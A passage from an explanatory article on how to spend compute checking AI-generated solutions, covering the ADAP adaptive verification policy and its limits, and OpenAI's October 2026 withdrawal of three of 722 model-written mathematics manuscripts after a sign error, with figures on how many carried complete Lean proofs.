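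If the system knows each candidate's chance of passing, the best policy is to run a check only when that chance is above one-third. Carrying on without a check uses another 30 units on average. A check uses 10 units and saves those 30 if the candidate passes. The high-scoring candidates are above the threshold, and the others are far below it.

In practice, nobody knows these chances for a new problem. The policy that Dughmi and colleagues propose, ADAP, therefore uses the scores only to rank candidates, and it searches in growing rounds:

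1. Write and score a batch of candidates, and add them to a pool.
2. Check the highest-scoring candidates in the pool, up to a limit, and stop if one passes.
3. Remove the candidates that failed, increase the batch size and the limit, and repeat.

When a check takes ten times as much compute as a candidate, the first round has 8 candidates and up to 6 checks. The second adds 32 candidates and allows 12 more checks, and both numbers double every round after that. The search ends after a check or two on an easy problem but generates hundreds of candidates on a hard one.

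If a higher score never means a lower chance of being right, ADAP's expected compute is at most 154 times that of the best policy that knows all the chances. That bound is too loose to be useful in practice, but ADAP did much better in experiments. It used 2.9 times less compute on 27 problems from a student mathematics competition, and 5.5 times less on 83 programming problems, than the fixed plan that used the least compute while solving all of them. With the same average budget as ADAP, the best fixed plan succeeded in only 74.4 percent of the mathematics trials and 88.0 percent of the programming trials.

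Those comparisons leave out every problem for which the model had produced no correct answer, including 33 of the 60 in mathematics. On such a problem, ADAP would keep using compute until somebody stopped it. The tenfold compute requirement for a check was also an assumption. For short programs, running the tests usually takes less compute than generating the attempt, so there is little reason to ration them. In mathematics, the check assumed to be compute-intensive was a comparison with the published answer, which stood in for a real verifier.

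### 722 manuscripts and a sign error

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematics problems. The next day it withdrew three of them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on.

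About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not, as Xena notes, and nobody had formally checked them. A wrong sign in a proof is the kind of error that Lean catches. The episode is weak evidence, though, because all three withdrawals came from one mistake. More than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a single mistake would probably have fallen among them anyway.

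A result can also have Lean code and still be unchecked. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42 percent. Xena counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that in around 38 cases the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper, so the code does not establish the conjecture. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem.

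Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result took between 1 and 20 million tokens. It is harder to tell how many more tokens formal checking takes. For an earlier release, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the tokens needed to find all ten solutions at about $2,000. That figure excludes translating the arguments into Lean, which the model did only afterwards. With a fixed budget, whether to use the next million tokens to check a finished proof or to attempt another problem depends on how many tokens translation takes.
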